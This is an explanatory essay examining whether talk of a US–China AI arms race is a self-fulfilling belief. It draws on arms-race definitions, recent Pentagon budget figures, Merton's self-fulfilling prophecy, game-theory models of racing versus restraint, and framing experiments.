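# Technological arms races and self-fulfilling beliefs: the case for examining the race assumption in AI policy

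## What an arms race is and how a belief can bring one about

An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up military capability in response to each other, faster than they otherwise would. Britain and Germany had one over battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union had one over nuclear weapons. Since the mid-2010s, officials, executives and journalists have also described an arms race in artificial intelligence (AI), usually between the United States and China. The label matters in policy arguments because slowing down looks like losing if a rival is racing and nobody can stop the race.

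Critics of the label suspect that it helps to create the thing it describes. Their argument is a chain of claims:

1. Governments or companies believe that an AI race is under way.
2. Because they believe it, they act differently: they spend more, test less or refuse limits they would otherwise accept.
3. Rivals see the change and respond.
4. The response looks like proof that the belief was right all along.
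5. People who notice this process, and examine the belief before acting on it, can weaken the chain.

Any link between the belief and the race may fail to hold. The rival may have been building at full speed anyway, in which case the belief was correct. Or a government may realize the belief is false but be unable to act on that because the other side still believes it. None of the links can be tested if "arms race" means only that rivals are hurrying.

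### Arms races and ordinary rivalry

The political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race more strictly. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, applied this definition to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). According to Scharre, Wallace counted only cases in which two or more states increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not because of politics at home. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and foreign and defence policies that depend heavily on each other. Wallace put normal historical growth in military budgets at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth during arms races at more than 10 per cent, sometimes 20 or 25. Other scholars set different thresholds or none, but most of them look for an unusually fast rise in spending.

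By this definition, a state that modernises its forces is not yet in an arms race, even if it has a particular rival in mind. Rivalry in trade or research is even further from being one. According to figures Scharre cites, Britain and Germany both more than doubled their output per head between 1830 and 1890, and neither country's growth cancelled the other's. When the same two countries later competed in battleships, each new ship mostly offset one on the other side, and the money spent could not be recovered.

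### Is the competition in AI an arms race?

Scharre argued in 2021 that AI competition was not an arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a missile, and most investment in it is private and unrelated to weapons. He accepted that the United States and China arguably meet Wallace's conditions that the rivals be comparable and interdependent, but argued that military spending on AI was too small to qualify. An outside estimate put AI research and development at about $5 billion in the 2020 US defence budget, or 0.7 per cent of the total. Wallace measured the growth rate of spending rather than a share of the budget, but the inference holds because the Pentagon could have doubled its AI spending and raised its total by less than one per cent.

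Scharre still held this view in October 2025, when he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, that the competition was "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense. He put AI at about 1 per cent of the defence budget, based on an estimate that was a couple of years old. He said defence leaders' spending did not match their claims that AI was their top priority.

Six months later the Pentagon asked for much more. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), part of the request for fiscal year 2027, includes $102.5 billion for AI and autonomous systems, about 7 per cent of the $1,450 billion total. Of that, $53.6 billion is for drones, defences against drones and the logistics to support them, and $46 billion is for computing infrastructure. Without the drone programme, the AI lines come to a little over 3 per cent of the total. According to Bloomberg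 Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), the whole request was 42 per cent larger than the current year's budget, and the budget of one small office for autonomous warfare would grow from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. If all the money for AI and autonomy were new, it would raise the Pentagon's total by roughly 10 per cent, which is Wallace's threshold. The spending argument is therefore no longer as close to decisive as it was in 2021.

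But Congress may not fund this request. The AI and drone money is part of a $350 billion package that the administration wanted to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bare Senate majority approve a budget bill. After the Democrats won the midterm elections, McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that such a bill was probably no longer viable. President Trump demanded the package again a week later, though Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, described the full request as unlikely to succeed. The bill outlined in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* has $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still talking in October about millions of one-way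 attack systems.

Wallace's definition also requires that the rivalry itself drive the growth in spending. The Department of War attributes its drone plans to lessons from recent conflicts, one of which had just ended and was with Iran, which is not a comparable power. Iran launched more than 4,400 drones in 39 days of fighting with the United States in early 2026, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). The calculation also covers only one country, while an arms race requires two. The strict label therefore remains unproven for AI, although the evidence on the American side is much closer to meeting it than when Scharre wrote.

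Many writers use the phrase without applying any such test. Charles Ferguson's *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) uses it as a plain description. James Lewis, in an essay for the think tank CEPA, calls it a tool of political rhetoric, useful for demanding money or attacking incumbents, and points out that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago. Lewis still assumes that China means to surpass the United States, and he thinks that companies chasing revenue do most of the competing.

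Scharre's main worry does not depend on the budget. He thinks that people who merely perceive a race may field AI systems before testing them properly. His example of haste is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose developers, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case supports his worry only by analogy.

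### The security dilemma

Scharre thinks the better description is a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to defend itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. The political scientist John Herz used the term as early as 1950.

Suppose two states face each other across a strait. The northern state fears a landing and buys a thousand armed drones to guard its beaches. A drone that can sink a landing craft can also hit a harbour on the far shore, and the southern state cannot know which use the northern state intends, so it orders fifteen hundred of its own. The northern planners know that their own drones were defensive, so they can think of no innocent reason for the southern order, and they buy more. Both states are now poorer without being safer, even though neither lied or wanted a war.

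Arming does not always end so badly. The political scientist Charles Glaser, whom Scharre cites, observes that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, since it may deter an attack. The harm comes from the rival's response. Arming can be sensible even for a state that expects a response. Scharre's concern about AI is speed. If one side lets machines decide faster than people can, the other may feel forced to do the same, leaving both with less control over how a war escalates and ends.

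A security dilemma can arise even if no one starts with a false belief. The northern state, for example, may have been right to fear a landing. Saying that a belief brought the race about is a stronger claim than saying there was a security dilemma.

### When a belief makes itself true

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the stronger claim its name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which describes an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is not, and depositors queue to withdraw their money. The queue frightens other depositors into joining it, and by the end of the next day the bank has failed. Merton contrasts this with predictions about Halley's comet, which have no effect on the comet's orbit.

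A self-fulfilling belief is one that starts out false or undecided and becomes true because people act on it. Merton's wording covers only false beliefs, but the wider definition suits arms races, where a rival government may not yet have decided whether to race. Merton mentions two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about. He gives this a few sentences and no historical case, so it illustrates the idea but is not evidence for it.

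Merton does offer evidence about race relations in the United States. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Exclusion left those workers with few other jobs, and many took the ones that employers offered during strikes. Merton looked at industries where the unions had since let Black workers in and found that the strikebreaking had almost disappeared.

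A critic who calls a belief self-fulfilling must therefore show that it was not already true, that it changed what people did, and that what they did made it true. For AI, this means finding out what China was doing before American officials began to act on the idea of a race, which American decisions would have been different without that idea, and whether China was responding to those decisions or following its own plans. Biggs (2009), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, adds that at least some of the people involved must misread the cause, assuming, as the depositors do, that the belief was true from the start. Biggs also stresses how hard all this is to demonstrate. It is harder for AI than for a bank, because nobody can inspect a rival's secret military programme the way an auditor could have checked the bank's books the day before the run.

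A prediction can also be self-defeating. In 2015, AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, hoping that the warning would help prevent one. Talk of a race can make one more or less likely, depending on who hears it and what they can do about it.

### Three beliefs in one frame

A frame is a way of describing a situation that defines what counts as the problem, who the parties are and which responses make sense. The race frame describes AI development as a contest with a finish line, in which one side wins and the other loses. In this frame, American laboratories' lead of six to twelve months over Chinese ones means the United States is winning. Scharre prefers the term "adoption competition", a contest over which military learns to use the technology well. The same lead matters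 little in his frame, because he estimates that the US military is at least five years behind the frontier. Given the same facts, someone who accepts the race frame will want faster laboratories, while someone who accepts Scharre's will want to reform military purchasing and training.

Part of the race frame's strength is that it packs together beliefs that people seldom defend separately.

- **The rival is racing.** This is a claim about what another government or company is doing now, and intelligence or public records can support it or count against it.
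- **The winner takes a lasting prize.** In its strong form this means a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals lastingly. The Department of War's case for its $46 billion of computing infrastructure is a milder version: the money is to build "enduring strategic advantage". Lewis rejects the idea outright. He expects the countries that adapt best to new technology to do better economically, and no country to rule the rest.
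- **Nobody can stop.** This is the inevitability claim, that the technology will arrive soon whatever any one actor does.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. China could be racing for a prize that would not last, or the prize could be real with nobody yet racing for it at full speed. Believing some of the claims can also make them true. Acting on the belief that a rival is racing can provoke the rival into it, and if everyone believes that stopping is impossible, nobody tries to stop, so the race continues. Belief does little to make the prize real, because how long a lead in AI lasts depends mostly on the technology and on how quickly others can copy it. But believing in the prize makes it more harmful to be wrong about the rival, an effect that game models make precise.

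### Reflective distance

Reflective distance means treating a frame as one description among several and testing its assumptions before acting on it. The term is not an established concept in sociology or security studies, and another writer could reasonably use it differently. The closest idea in the older literature is Merton's remedy for a self-fulfilling prophecy, which is to question the original assumption and redefine the situation.

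An official keeps such a distance by checking whether the rival is building at an abnormal rate, whether or not the check shows that there is a race. Scharre's use of Wallace's definition is a fair example of such a check, and the 2027 budget request shows why the check has to be repeated.

Merton wrote that false ideas do not vanish when someone points out the truth, and he expected little from educational campaigns against prejudice, partly because the teachers shared it. In his strikebreaking example, the facts changed because unions began admitting workers they had excluded. If arms races work the same way, a policymaker who only stops believing in the race has not yet changed anything a rival can see.

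It also matters who holds the belief. Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Only the states can be in an arms race in the strict sense, since companies have no military budgets, but a belief can be self-fulfilling at either level. The company race looks more like the bank run, in which a depositor who sees that the rumour is false and leaves her money in the bank loses her savings without saving the bank.

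## How expecting a race makes racing the best choice

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, can describe exactly the problem of the depositor who doubts the rumour but cannot safely ignore the queue. In a simple example, two states must each decide whether to hold back on a new weapon or race to build it, without first seeing the other's decision. If both hold back, each gets 4 points. If only one races, it gets 5 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets 2, because their efforts mostly cancel out and both have spent the money.

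| A state's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 5 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Racing then yields an average of 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p points, and holding back yields 4p. Racing is better by 2 − p points, which is at least one point however much the state trusts its rival. Both states can work this out, so both race and get 2 points each, when they could have had 4 each if both had held back.

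This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which racing is the better choice for each side whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. On these numbers, an official who learns that the other side is not racing should still race. If competition in AI has this structure, the second link in the critics' argument fails, because expecting a race does not change anyone's best choice. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that AI competition is not a prisoner's dilemma, and that the assumption that it is one is central to the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks.

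### When racing can hurt both sides

Suppose a race leads to an accident that harms both states, perhaps because the builders skip tests. Each state's payoff then falls by 2 in every outcome where either state races.

| A state's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 4 | −2 |
| It races | 3 | 0 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, racing now has an expected payoff of 3p, and holding back has an expected payoff of 4p − 2(1 − p), or 6p − 2. Holding back is better when p is above 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 70 per cent should therefore hold back, and one that puts it at 60 per cent should race, even if both agree on every payoff in the table.

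The game has become a stag hunt, in which each side does best to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race if it expects the other to race. The name comes from Rousseau's parable of hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. The game has two Nash equilibria, both sides holding back and both racing, because in either case neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The states' beliefs can determine which one occurs. If each state puts p, the probability that the other will hold back, at 50 per cent, both race, and each then sees the other racing and concludes that it was right to worry. If both had started at 80 per cent, neither would have raced.

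The threshold of 2/3 depends on how bad the accident is. If each side loses c points in an accident, the threshold is 2/(1 + c). It falls to one half when each side loses 3 points, and to a quarter when each loses 7. If each side loses less than 1 point, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

A belief in a lasting prize has the opposite effect. Suppose officials think that the loser of the race will be permanently at the winner's mercy, and so value that outcome at −7 before the accident instead of 0. They should then hold back only if they are more than 90 per cent sure that the rival will too. If they hold back and the rival races, they will be 9 points worse off than if they had raced, compared with 2 points before.

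A government's beliefs about its rival's conduct therefore determine p, while its beliefs about the prize and the danger determine how high p has to be. Good news about the rival may change nothing if officials are convinced that the prize is enormous. Officials could also change course without any news about the rival if they came to take the danger more seriously.

The rival's conduct may depend on what the government does, though the analysis so far has treated it as fixed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Suppose the rival can see the government's choice, and has a 60 per cent chance of holding back if it sees restraint but only a 20 per cent chance if it sees racing. In the game with the accident, restraint then has an expected payoff of 1.6 and racing 0.6. A government that overlooked this reaction and used 60 per cent in both cases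 would calculate 1.6 for restraint and 1.8 for racing, and would race. If the rival is responsive enough, restraint is the better choice even in the original prisoner's dilemma. With chances of 80 and 10 per cent, restraint yields 3.2 and racing 2.3.

It is harder to say which of the two games describes AI. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, favour the stag hunt. They point out that one country's use of an AI model need not stop another from using it. For example, anyone can download and run the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. They also point out that both powers would gain from preventing accidents and miscalculation. But players can gain from cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma too. The games differ in whether a country does better by racing while the other holds back than it does when both hold back, which Babic and Wong do not estimate.

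### How fear spreads between states that want peace

The model so far assumes that each state knows the other's payoffs and is unsure only of what the other will choose. Real governments also do not know how much their rivals want to win. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that this uncertainty can rule out the peaceful outcome of a stag hunt even when almost nobody wants a race.

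In their model, two states simultaneously decide whether to build new weapons. A state loses d if only its rival arms, and gains a small amount, μ, if only it arms. Arming also has a cost, c, which varies between governments. Each government alone knows its own c, because it includes political costs and the other uses leaders had for the money. A government whose c is below μ arms whatever its rival does. Any other government prefers not to arm if it is confident that its rival won't.

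Let d be 10 and μ be 1, and let the cost of arming, c, be anywhere from 0 to 9 with equal likelihood. One government in nine then has a cost below 1 and arms whatever it expects its rival to do. Since the rival might be one of these, a government with a cost between 1 and 2 finds it safer to arm as well, although it would have held back against a rival it trusted. Two governments in nine now arm, which makes holding back too risky for a government with a cost between 2 and 3. Repeating this reasoning raises the threshold to 4, then 5, and eventually 9, at which point every possible government arms, including the eight in nine that would have held back against a rival they trusted.

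Baliga and Sjöström call the requirement for this the multiplier condition. Let F(c) be the share of governments whose cost is at or below c. If F(c) × d is at least as large as c for every possible cost, an arms race is the only equilibrium and happens with certainty, however rare the incorrigible armers are. If too few governments have low costs, the condition fails, and fear can stop spreading before it reaches everyone. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) describes another barrier, a group of governments so averse to arming that they would hold back even against a rival certain to arm. If costs in the example run up to 12, the cost below which governments arm stops rising at 4, and a third of governments arm, although only one in twelve would have done so out of greed.

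Unlike Merton's depositors, who were wrong about their bank, the governments in this model are not wrong about anything. Each knows that its rival is probably as peaceful and as frightened as it is, and it arms because that is the best choice against a frightened rival. Reflective distance may therefore not be enough to prevent a race. A policymaker could examine the belief that the other side is bent on racing, correctly judge the odds to be eight to one against it, and still have to race.

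The fear has to be mutual, however. If one side's motives become common knowledge, meaning that both sides know them and know that the other knows, there is again an equilibrium in which peaceful governments hold back. Only one of the two governments would need to make its motives common knowledge, though it cannot do that merely by changing its own mind.

The model is highly simplified, with states that act only once and cannot watch each other build. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that because it assumes mutual distrust drives the race, it cannot settle the old dispute with deterrence theorists. Those theorists hold that wars happen when aggressors are not frightened enough, and they would give the opposite advice based on the same history.

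### What talk can and cannot repair

The two governments could try to avoid a race by talking before they decide. The obvious objection is that each government wants its rival unarmed, whatever it plans to do itself, so each will claim peaceful intentions and neither will learn anything from the other's claim.

Baliga and Sjöström found a way round this. In their extended game, each side announces "Dove" or "Hawk" before choosing whether to build. The announcement is not binding and does not directly affect payoffs. Governments fall into three groups by how readily they arm. The most peaceful say "Dove" and mean it. The toughest, including all those that would arm whatever their rival did, also say "Dove", because they hope to arm against a rival that trusts them. Those in between care most about matching their rival, and they say "Hawk" because the exchange then shows them what the rival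 will do. If both say "Hawk", neither builds, because each has shown that it is not one of the toughest. If the messages differ, both build. If both say "Dove", the peaceful hold back and the toughest build.

The benefit comes from the middle group, the fairly tough governments, identifying themselves. In the numerical example, fear kept growing because there was always another government slightly more reluctant than the last. Identifying the middle group breaks that sequence, so peaceful governments can trust a dovish message as long as the toughest are rare. When μ is small enough, the chance of an arms race drops from certainty to nearly zero.

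But there is always another equilibrium, in which each side ignores everything the other says. Even in the better equilibrium, a peaceful government occasionally meets an aggressive one that pretends to be peaceful, and ends up worse off. The model's historical example is Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 without meaning to keep it. In a prisoner's dilemma, such talk has no effect, because each side already knows that the other does best by racing. Diplomacy between AI powers therefore again depends on whether racing while the other side holds back is better than mutual restraint.

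Talk by outsiders can also make arming more likely. In their 2011 paper, Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist in one of the two countries who always gains from that country's aggression. Everybody knows what he wants, and he knows how ready his country's leaders are to fight, but he can only make a public statement. In the version of the example with costs up to 12, the foreign government's chance of arming is one in three without the extremist. It rises to five in six when he makes a hawkish speech, because the foreign government knows that he speaks only when his words will tip his own leaders into arming. His silence also raises the chance, to above one half, because it suggests that the leaders may be so hawkish that they need no encouragement.

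Both governments would be better off if they both ignored him, but neither can safely ignore him alone because each expects the other to react. A politician or executive who talks up an AI race could have the same effect even on listeners who do not believe the claims, as long as they expect the rival to respond.

### Does the danger of AI outweigh the prize?

Several researchers have built game-theory models of AI, and they disagree mainly about whether the danger is large enough, and of the right kind, to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, has sliders for readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. That fairly reflects the evidence, because nobody has measured the payoffs.

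The formal work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice*, published in 2016 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, teams race to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Each team decides how much caution to give up for speed, and the winner's level of caution determines the chance of a disaster. More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely, and knowing a lot about a rival's progress can too. Knowing that a rival has agreed to stop raises p, but knowing how close it is to finishing does not.

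In the 2016 model, the harm a team suffers from a disaster can never be greater than the value of winning. This is an important restriction, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) set out to remove it in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Modellers since 2016 have allowed the harm to be of any size.

### The argument that a race defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant the assumptions of those who advocate racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that a race would be disastrous under those same assumptions, for three reasons.

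If superintelligence could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the system was finished. Or it might steal the system, which would erase the lead. If the winner did pull ahead of every army on Earth, its AI must have improved extremely fast, which is when people are most likely to lose control of it. And if the winners kept control, whoever ran the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory could end democracy in the United States.

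Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, their name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, racing together 1, and holding back alone 0. (Their printed table lists the column player's payoff first.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will. Because this threshold is so low, they infer that checks on a rival's compliance can work even if they are far from perfect.

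The bar is low because the payoff for winning alone is only 2. Someone who thinks a state could win alone, keep control of its AI and keep its constitution would set that payoff above 10, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again. The three dangers are reasons for a low figure, but they do not determine what it should be. The danger to democracy is the weakest reason, since the leaders making the decision might expect to hold the power themselves.

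In another of their examples, whether American leaders build superintelligence depends on what they believe about China. Suppose they see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not. If they regard Chinese dominance and loss of control as equally bad, they will build, because the risk of losing control is smaller. If they put the chance of China building it at 5 per cent, the same reasoning would lead them to stop, even though their view of both disasters had not changed.

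Katzke and Futerman also suggest that two states could trust each other once both had shown that they were reliably rational. Baliga and Sjöström's result counts heavily against this. The governments in their model are perfectly rational and know this about each other, but they still arm, because a government can know that its rival is rational without knowing what its rival wants.

### Putting thresholds on the race

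The RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a formula for the point at which one game turns into the other. In its model, one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. Each country can develop at its normal pace or accelerate by neglecting safety. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c.

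Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, so the expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in a stag hunt, a type of coordination game. The report shows when the AGI race would be a prisoner's dilemma but does not estimate A, B or c, so despite its title, it does not find that the race is one.

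By the same formula, a country should keep to its normal pace if the chance that its rival will do so is above (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. If x is 0.3 and being first is worth 100 points more than being second, the gain from accelerating alone is 20 points. With a danger of 10 points, both countries race. With a danger of 25 points, each must be more than 80 per cent sure that the other will hold back before doing so itself. With a danger of 80 points, each need only be more than 25 per cent sure. Another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise finds that adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation, could create conditions for cooperation.

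Abraham and colleagues then let the game run for many rounds, with some chance in each that AGI arrives and ends it. Until then, both countries collect the ordinary returns from AI. Suppose they are in a prisoner's dilemma by a margin of 10 points, but careful development earns a country 2 points a round more than accelerating would while its rival is being careful. Restraint is then stable if the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below one in six. The choice therefore also depends on how soon governments expect AGI. Two governments that think it is far off can find restraint worthwhile, but they will race if they become convinced it is close. This version of the argument holds only if careful development earns more in the meantime, which is open to question.

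The model assumes that both countries see the prize and the danger in the same way. Its designers list this as a limitation, and it is the most serious one for the question of self-fulfilling beliefs. A government that fears losing control of AI may well face one that does not, and the model cannot show what would happen in that case.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues ask when pure self-interest would lead a state to stop developing superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if that state wins, while pausing carries none but makes winning less likely. They express the loss from catastrophe, C, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, so a C of 3 means a loss three times that value. They also vary the winner's advantage, W, from 0 to 1, and the technological uncertainty,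 σ (sigma), which makes the outcome depend less on speed.

For two equally capable states, the formulas give two thresholds. Above the lower one, pausing is the best response to a rival that pauses, and above the upper one, it is the best response even to a rival that races.

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
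| Smaller prize (W = 0.7), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| Winner takes all (W = 1), higher uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race. Above the upper threshold, both pause whether or not they trust each other. Between the two, they are in a stag hunt, and the formulas give how much trust each state needs in order to pause. In the first row's case, a state that puts C at 2 should pause only if it is about 79 per cent sure that its rival will. If it puts C at 4, about 31 per cent is enough.

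A race between unequal rivals is harder to stop. With a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale and the first row's assumptions, the leader should pause even against a racing rival once C passes about 1.4. The state behind should keep racing until C reaches about 3.6, because the leader's pause is its best chance to catch up. Between those values, the state behind will not match any restraint by the leader, and it has not misread the situation.

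These thresholds seem low. Anyone who believes that superintelligence could end civilisation would presumably put the loss at more than nine times the value of winning, and should then want their own country to stop whatever China or America does. Either governments do not believe this, or the model leaves out something that keeps them racing. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived loss from a catastrophe has been rising, and cite open letters, polls and the government AI safety institutes founded from 2023 onwards. These are evidence of concern, but not of how large any government thinks that loss would be compared with the value of winning.

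The model also makes pausing more attractive than a real moratorium would be. When both states pause, one of them still wins the race safely, and each has an even chance of being the winner. A state that pauses while an equal rival races still wins 18 per cent of the time. These assumptions fit slow, careful development better than a ban, and a government that expected a ban to leave it with nothing would need a higher C before it agreed. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Anyone can check the algebra, but the definition of "pause" favours the institute's position.

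### When a shared catastrophe does not deter

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes the opposite, that making the catastrophe worse does nothing to slow a race. In the model, two states are already racing, and one of them will deploy AGI first. The system is safe with probability π, in which case the leader gets most of its value, V, and the follower gets a small share or none. Otherwise, both suffer a catastrophic loss, D. Deployment costs the leader an amount I.

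The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. If the winner takes everything, a state deploys as soon as the value of AGI, V, is above I/π. But deploying has a positive expected value only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If π is one half, I is 1 and D is 10, states will rush to deploy once V is above 2, although they lose on average until V reaches 12. If D rises to 100, the second threshold rises to 102 while the first stays at 2. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, and it widens as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

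In the worked example, holding back beats racing by p(1 + c) − 2, where c is the harm from the accident. If p is zero, the accident again has no effect on the choice, and racing is better by 2 points however terrible the accident is. Tan in effect assumes that p is zero. His model treats the opponent's acceleration as the default, so a state that waits only hands the decision to its rival. Roussel, Katzke and their colleagues allow that the rival might stop. The two sides agree on the mathematics and differ mainly over the claim that a race is inevitable, which Tan builds into his model as a premise. His conclusion would hold for any two governments that were both convinced of that claim.

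Danger could also restrain a race if the careless side bore it alone. In the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses to compare language models with human players, two companies choose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. Unsafe development is faster and earns more in every round, but each unsafe choice raises the chance that the company loses everything it has earned, while its competitor loses nothing. Caution therefore protects the company that exercises it, which it does not do in Tan's model. AI probably carries both kinds of danger, since a faulty product mainly hurts the firm that sells it, while the harm from a system beyond anyone's control would not fall mainly on its developer.

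Tan also shows that fear of catastrophe can speed up a race. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI has a 90 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80 per cent chance. It then has an extra incentive to deploy first, worth a tenth of D, which grows with the size of the catastrophe. If both states think this way, both hurry, though at least one is mistaken about whose system is safer. Persuading governments that AI is dangerous may therefore not calm them if they think the danger lies in a rival's AGI rather than in AGI itself.

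### Does calling it a race change how people play?

In all of these models, two games with the same payoffs are the same game, whatever they are called. In the laboratory, though, the name affects how people play. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had Stanford students play a prisoner's dilemma with identical rules, calling it the "Wall Street Game" for some and the "Community Game" for others. About one third cooperated under the first name and about two thirds under the second. Reputation was a much poorer guide to the students' choices, as those whom dormitory advisers thought most likely to cooperate played much like those thought least likely. The name had a similar effect among trainee pilots in Israel.

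The word "community" might have this effect by making people want to cooperate, or by making them expect the other player to cooperate. The second explanation works only if many people are willing to cooperate with a cooperator even when cheating would pay more. For these people, a game whose money payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma is a stag hunt, so whether they cooperate depends on what they expect the other player to do.

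The economist Tore Ellingsen and colleagues tested the two explanations in *Social Framing Effects* (2012). They first partially replicated the earlier result, using a "Community Game" and a "Stock Market Game". The effect of the name disappeared when only one of the two players controlled their own move, and also when the players moved one after the other. If the name had made people more generous, it should have had an effect in both of these versions too. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that the name works through beliefs about what the other player will do.

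This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the first step in the critics' argument, that the race frame changes choices, and it fits the stag hunt well. But it does not carry over easily to states. The students had almost nothing to go on except the name, whereas governments have intelligence services, a history with each other and months to debate. Both players also heard the same name from a neutral experimenter and could assume that the other had heard it too. American officials who talk of a race do not know which description their Chinese counterparts use among themselves, and people abroad may interpret a speech meant for voters at home quite differently. National decisions also involve ministries and legislatures with their own interests, which may weaken the effect of a word or, if some of them benefit from the race, strengthen it.

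When players moved in turn and one could see what the other had done, the game's name stopped mattering. This result is probably the most relevant to states. By analogy, talk of a race should influence governments more when they have to guess at each other's conduct, as with secret military programmes, than when they can observe it, as with large data centres.

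## How the language of an AI race spread in the United States

American officials heard about an AI race from generals, executives, investors and philanthropists, most of whom wanted the government to act, whereas the Stanford students heard the name of their game from an experimenter who had nothing to gain from how they played. To judge whether the belief changed American policy, one needs to know who spread it, what they asked for and whether they got it.

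### Before and after China's 2017 plan

Accounts of the AI race usually start in 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in Transformer, traces American fears of defeat to that year. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS placed a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the contest to the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, said that restrictions in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military.

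*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was an early objection to race rhetoric, which it treats as a risk separate from those of an actual race. People who think they are racing may cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, even if their rival is doing nothing unusual. Contributors to *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School, were still making this argument. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, they think the framing is powerful more because it can fulfil itself than because it is accurate.

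The language of competition is older than the Chinese plan, though the plan may have given Americans a definite opponent. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University searched more than 4,000 articles about AI from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs for descriptions of a race or rivalry. Its brief, *Mainframes*, reports that the number of articles with these descriptions grew between 2012 and 2019, but their share of AI coverage peaked in 2015.

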